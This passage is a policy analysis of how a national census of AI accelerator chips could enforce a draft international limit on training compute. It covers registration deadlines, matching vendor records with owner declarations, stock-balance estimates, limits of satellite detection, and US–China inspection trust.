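The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. To enforce these limits, the draft would require every "covered chip cluster" to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. A cluster qualifies if it has more than 16 H100e of computing capacity, or more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a job, or are connected by network links faster than 25 gigabits per second.

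The Virginia server's computing capacity, 8 H100e, is half the limit, but its memory, about 1,130 gigabytes, is not far below the memory limit. Two such servers in the same building would exceed the memory limit. A single server with eight B200s would exceed both limits, so smaller purchases cross the limits with each new generation of chips.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. At half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, the chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues also chose 16 because they expect smaller clusters to be too hard to find, and they think even clusters of 16 will be challenging to find.

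Each country would have 120 days to locate and inventory its clusters and move them into declared facilities. Owners would have to report their clusters to their own government, which would submit a register of locations, chip types, quantities, network connections and, where available, serial numbers. The register has no required field for the owner, so a halt census would have to add one. Authorities would check the declarations against several years of sales records from chip companies, server makers and distributors.

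The 120-day deadline conflicts with the timetable in the draft's appendix, which has authorities register clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters between 16 and 100 H100e take until the second year. The early dates assume that authorities were tracking the larger clusters before the agreement took effect.

A US government that started from nothing would need about four months to get survey answers from owners, which would leave almost no time to check them before the deadline. With a questionnaire ready in advance, it would have nearly three months to check them.

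A halt census could skip the slowest part of the plan, moving chips, because it only has to record where the chips are. The draft would let most large data centers stay where they are, under private ownership, but would relocate clusters smaller than 1,000 H100e to monitored buildings.

### Other proposals

Many of these ideas are older. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed tracking chips from the factory onward, and in 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues listed a registry of chip locations among their verification methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) comes closer to a counting procedure, in which owners would report their chips and international inspectors would count them and install cameras to make sure none left the building. Scher and Thiergart preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because developers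 may learn to spread one training run across many small sites. That is a good reason to build a census around serial numbers instead of a list of buildings.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a census of existing chips based on chip makers' records and government registries. They expect it to cover most but not all chips. Their main proposal is that future chips carry a secure processor that could prove what the chip had been doing.

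*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that declared chips do what their owners claim from showing that nobody has a large undeclared stock. It describes six layers of verification, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. Much of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet or needs testing, but whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner.

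In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that seven include a chip location registry. They conclude that the proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers 28 mechanisms for enforcing limits on research. One group of these mechanisms checks how declared chips are used, which a count can't show.

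### A counting procedure

Suppose the US government orders a count of all accelerators in the country as of January 1. Using a single date avoids counting a chip twice if it moves between sites, and Virginia's county tax returns use the same date.

The government should first collect the vendors' delivery records. Server makers and integrators would supply shipment files and build records, Nvidia and AMD would supply sales files, and Broadcom would supply records of its TPU deliveries. Owners would then fill in their declarations on a blank form. If the form already listed the chips the government knew about, an owner could confirm those and leave out the rest.

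Officials would then match the two sets of records by serial number, shipment and site, or could use the model, quantity, buyer and delivery date where serial numbers are missing. Each accelerator should have one entry, with separate fields for its owner, operator, site and condition.

| Result of the match | Possible innocent explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery without a declaration | The buyer resold, exported or scrapped the chip | Ask the buyer for proof |
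| Declaration without a delivery | The owner bought it secondhand or from a seller the survey missed | Trace the seller and ask about its other customers |
| Delivery and declaration at different sites | The owner moved it | Check the declared site |
| Two declarations for one serial number | The owner and a tenant both reported it | Keep one entry that names both |

The next step is to check each site's declaration against its power and tax records. A site with 4,000 GB200s needs about 9 megawatts for computing equipment. If the utility's meter shows a steady 25 megawatts, the owner should be able to identify the other machines or the cooling that accounts for the difference. These records can reveal a hall full of undeclared chips, but a few racks would go unnoticed among the ordinary servers.

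Inspectors would visit the sites with the largest mismatches first. They should also visit some sites where all the records match, because a seller and a buyer who work together can keep matching false records. At each site they would read serial numbers electronically from running machines and look for machines that aren't on the list.

After the count, owners would have to report chip movements. Under the draft agreement, governments would give 14 days' notice of every planned transfer, inside the country or across a border, and update the register every 90 days. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials certified that it had been destroyed. A sale from the Virginia owner to a company in Texas would leave a government record for the first time.

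### The national balance

A simple calculation can show whether the declarations are roughly complete:

**Expected stock = imports + domestic output − exports − retirements**

**Unexplained stock = expected stock − declared stock**

"Domestic output" here means accelerators that never passed through customs. A chip made in Arizona but packaged in Taiwan already counts as an import.

The following example uses round numbers, and its total is smaller than the real US stock:

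| Item | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Imported or made in the United States | 15.0 |
| Exported | −0.5 |
| Retired | −0.3 |
| **Expected stock** | **14.2** |
| Declared by owners | −13.6 |
| **Unexplained stock** | **0.6** |

Owners have declared about 96 percent of the expected stock, leaving about 0.6 million H100e unexplained. A 5 percent error in the first line would be larger than that, at 0.75 million H100e, so the true remainder could be anywhere from below zero to 1.35 million.

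The balance therefore can't reveal a hidden site of 10,000 H100e. The first line would have to be accurate to within 0.07 percent and the other lines nearly perfect. A 10 percent error in retirements would be 30,000 H100e, the size of three such sites.

Published data leave a larger gap. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could assign 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e to specific companies. (They call these "chips," but the figures match Epoch's totals in H100e.) Another 1.1 million belonged to owners in China, and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. They think further research could trace much of that 3.4 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A US count with full access to company files should leave fewer H100e unaccounted for, but the example's 0.6 million shows that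 a national total alone might not narrow the gap much further.

### What matching adds

The net figure of 0.6 million can understate the discrepancies, because those in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose vendor files account for the whole expected stock of 14.2 million H100e, and 13.5 million of that matches a declaration. Then 0.7 million has a delivery record but no declaration, and a net figure of 0.6 million implies that another 0.1 million has a declaration but no delivery record.

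Officials can work through the 0.7 million shipment by shipment. They might find 0.4 million in warehouses and at unfinished sites, and 0.2 million that the buyers had resold to American companies that never received a declaration form. The last 0.1 million would fill about 560 racks of GB200s. Investigators could start from their serial numbers, buyers and delivery locations, which the government would know.

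The same method can reveal a site of 10,000 H100e, which needs only 56 of these racks. If a server maker delivered 1,000 racks to a company and the company declared 944, the missing 56 would be easy to notice. In the national balance, 56 racks would be far smaller than the error in the import figure.

Matching can't directly find a chip that is missing from both lists. Statisticians who study population censuses have a method for estimating how many people two lists both missed, and it would work here too if a chip's absence from one list had nothing to do with its absence from the other:

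**Missing from both = (delivery only × declaration only) ÷ matched**

In the example, this is 0.7 × 0.1 ÷ 13.5, or about 5,000 H100e. The formula gives a reasonable estimate of clerical omissions, but it is poor at estimating deliberate concealment, because someone who hides chips from the census has probably tried to keep them out of the sellers' files too. The real number could therefore be much higher.

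### How small a cluster to count

The census gets much harder for smaller clusters. For each cluster size, the table shows the draft's registration dates and the methods that Scher and colleagues consider very useful for domestic authorities. The training times are again based on chips running at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers.

| Cluster size, H100e | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Registration date in the draft | Very useful methods |
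|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Declarations, sales records, inspections, interviews, satellite images |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Declarations, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Declarations, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, sting operations |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Declarations, payments to owners, sting operations |

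Satellites can reliably detect data centers that draw about 10 megawatts or more, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate with 10,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). They cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that detected every data center in its sample above that power level and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

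More efficient chips make this worse because the satellite limit depends on power. Based on the power figures for installed chips, 10 megawatts of computing equipment could be either about 6,900 H100s or enough GB200s to provide about 11,500 H100e. Newer chips will let owners fit even more computing below the limit.

A count of large training sites could be useful within weeks, because most of those sites are already public and relatively few companies own them. Scher and colleagues expect the first days of registration to cover most of the world's AI chips. They assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few huge clusters hold most of the capacity, fitted to the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Small clusters are probably underrepresented in those data, so they may hold more of the chips than the curve implies. Still, hyperscalers own so much of the total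 that the general conclusion is probably right.

The smallest clusters hold little capacity, but finding them would take most of the inspectors' work. If only 1 percent of the roughly 22 million H100e in the United States were in clusters averaging 50 H100e, inspectors would have 4,400 clusters to find. Nobody has published the actual number of small clusters. Some would be in universities and ordinary offices, where the owner might never have heard of a covered chip cluster.

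Whether this work is necessary depends on the training limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other 2025 proposals, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, that would ban training only above 10^27 operations. A hidden site of 10,000 H100e would need more than three years to reach that limit, but just over a day to reach 10^24. A halt with the higher limit could therefore rely mostly on counting large sites, if hidden sites couldn't combine their work. Even so, *A Narrow Path* would require licenses for hardware equivalent to about 100 H100s or more, and *Keep the Future Human* for about 1,000 or more.

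### Which records to use for each owner

| Owner | First record to request | Best comparison | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Fixed-asset registers | Shipment files, and Broadcom's deliveries of TPUs | Moves between a company's own sites |
| Specialist GPU clouds | Inventories and rack lists held by lenders | Power agreements and customer contracts | Clouds that didn't borrow against their chips |
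| AI developers with their own sites | Site inventories | Power equipment, permits and shipment files | Shared or unclear ownership |
| Universities, startups and other companies | Server makers' shipment files | Support registrations and county tax returns | Secondhand machines and states without an equipment tax |
| Resellers and distributors | Stock and sales lists | Customs records and bank transfers | False end users |
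| Government agencies | Purchase contracts | Visits by inspectors with security clearances | Secret sites and purchases through contractors |

The main difficulty in counting a hyperscaler's chips is checking one very long inventory. Small owners are harder to identify, so the census depends more on sellers' files for them.

### Double counting

Suppose a GPU cloud owns 50,000 chips in a landlord's building, rents them to an AI developer and uses them as collateral for a bank loan. The cloud, the landlord, the developer and the bank might all list the same chips, and adding their lists together would give 200,000. Keeping one entry per serial number would give the correct count of 50,000, with four companies that may know something about those chips.

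Nvidia's file may list a GPU, while the server maker's file lists the tray that holds it and the owner's file lists the rack, so officials need the build records to connect them. They should also match physical chips model by model and convert to H100e only at the end. Otherwise, an extra B200 entered by mistake could cancel out two missing H100s.

Clusters are a poor basic unit for the same reason. Two buildings may work as one cluster this month and as two the next, while the number of chips stays the same. Analysts can use a register of chips to list clusters under any definition. If they recorded only clusters, they would need a new survey whenever the threshold changed.

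### Owners' incentives

An owner who expects a halt has good reasons to hide chips. Declaring them could lead to a shutdown order, and undeclared chips might become more valuable once others stop working. The threshold also gives small owners a reason to split a cluster between two buildings. The draft prohibits this, but officials would notice it only if they added up each buyer's purchases.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips outright or subsidize electricity for owners who move their machines to monitored buildings. Governments could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs and hides them. Payments could work well for a startup with three old servers, but a hyperscaler with billions of dollars of hardware would care more about whether it could keep running existing models, which the draft allows under monitoring.

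Compensation creates the opposite problem, because owners could declare chips they don't have or claim that broken ones work. The government should therefore pay only after an inspector has read the serial number from a working chip or taken possession of a broken one.

Whistleblowers are useful against larger schemes because a secret site of 10,000 H100e needs electricians, technicians and suppliers as well as researchers, and any of them could report it. The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, void nondisclosure agreements that would stop them from reporting, and offer them and their families asylum. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and say that how well such programs work depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

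### Classified facilities

Military and intelligence agencies may have accelerators that the government doesn't want to list, even in a confidential census. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these agencies may not want any monitoring. The draft would allow different methods at sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors.

For a purely domestic count, inspectors with security clearances could visit these sites and report only a total. In the earlier example, a classified total of 0.2 million H100e would reduce the unexplained stock from 0.6 million to 0.4 million. Congress could ask a second cleared team to repeat the count, but a foreign government would have to trust the number. The US government could also claim that any chips it wanted to hide were part of the classified total.

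Sales records make it somewhat harder to invent a total. Scher and colleagues expect that even secret programs bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, so an invented total should conflict with the vendors' deliveries. Foreign inspectors could also measure a site's power use and heat from outside, which would give an upper limit on the number of running chips but not on the number in storage. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for inspecting from outside. It let inspectors weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile plants but not enter the plants.

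### Whether a foreign government could trust the count

China would have little reason to accept a US count just because American officials found it consistent. Aarne and Petrie warn that a government could get companies to falsify their records. An owner's false declaration would normally conflict with the seller's file, but not if the government told both companies what to write.

Falsifying records across the whole supply chain would be harder. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory. Many server assemblers are Taiwanese. To hide a large number of chips, the US government might need several foreign companies to change their records in matching ways. China could reasonably worry that they would cooperate, since most are based in countries allied with or dependent on the United States.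 Even honestly reported production totals have the same problem as the national balance, because a small percentage error amounts to more chips than a hidden site would hold.

Spot checks would be more convincing. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors review samples of the sales data instead of the complete files. Aarne and Petrie give a formula for random tests of newly made chips that works for these samples too:

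**Chance of selecting at least one hidden rack = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n***

Here *p* is the fraction of racks that inspectors check and *n* is the number of hidden racks. If Chinese inspectors chose 5 percent of all racks at random from the vendors' files, they would have a 94 percent chance of selecting at least one of the 56 racks in a hidden site of 10,000 H100e. With a 1 percent sample, the chance would be 43 percent.

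If the expected stock of 14.2 million H100e consisted entirely of GB200 racks, a 5 percent sample would be about 3,900 racks. That is manageable because many would be in the same buildings. But the inspectors would have to choose the racks themselves and arrive before anyone could move a missing rack into place. The method also fails if the vendors have deleted the 56 racks from their files.

China could also use its own satellites and spies to check the largest American sites without permission. The draft would have both governments run independent verification programs and receive all the information the coalition collects. Koopmanschap and Barten still don't think it's possible to rule out that a determined government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They haven't modeled how the United States and China would check each other, and they base their estimate of what satellites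 can find on a single public analysis.

The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year, which it calls challenge inspections, and gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. A serious weakness is that each inspection needs the consensus of an executive council that initially has only two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other government still wouldn't know how many chips were inside. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model, gives each member the right to request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. A US count would be more credible abroad if the country under suspicion had no vote on the inspection.
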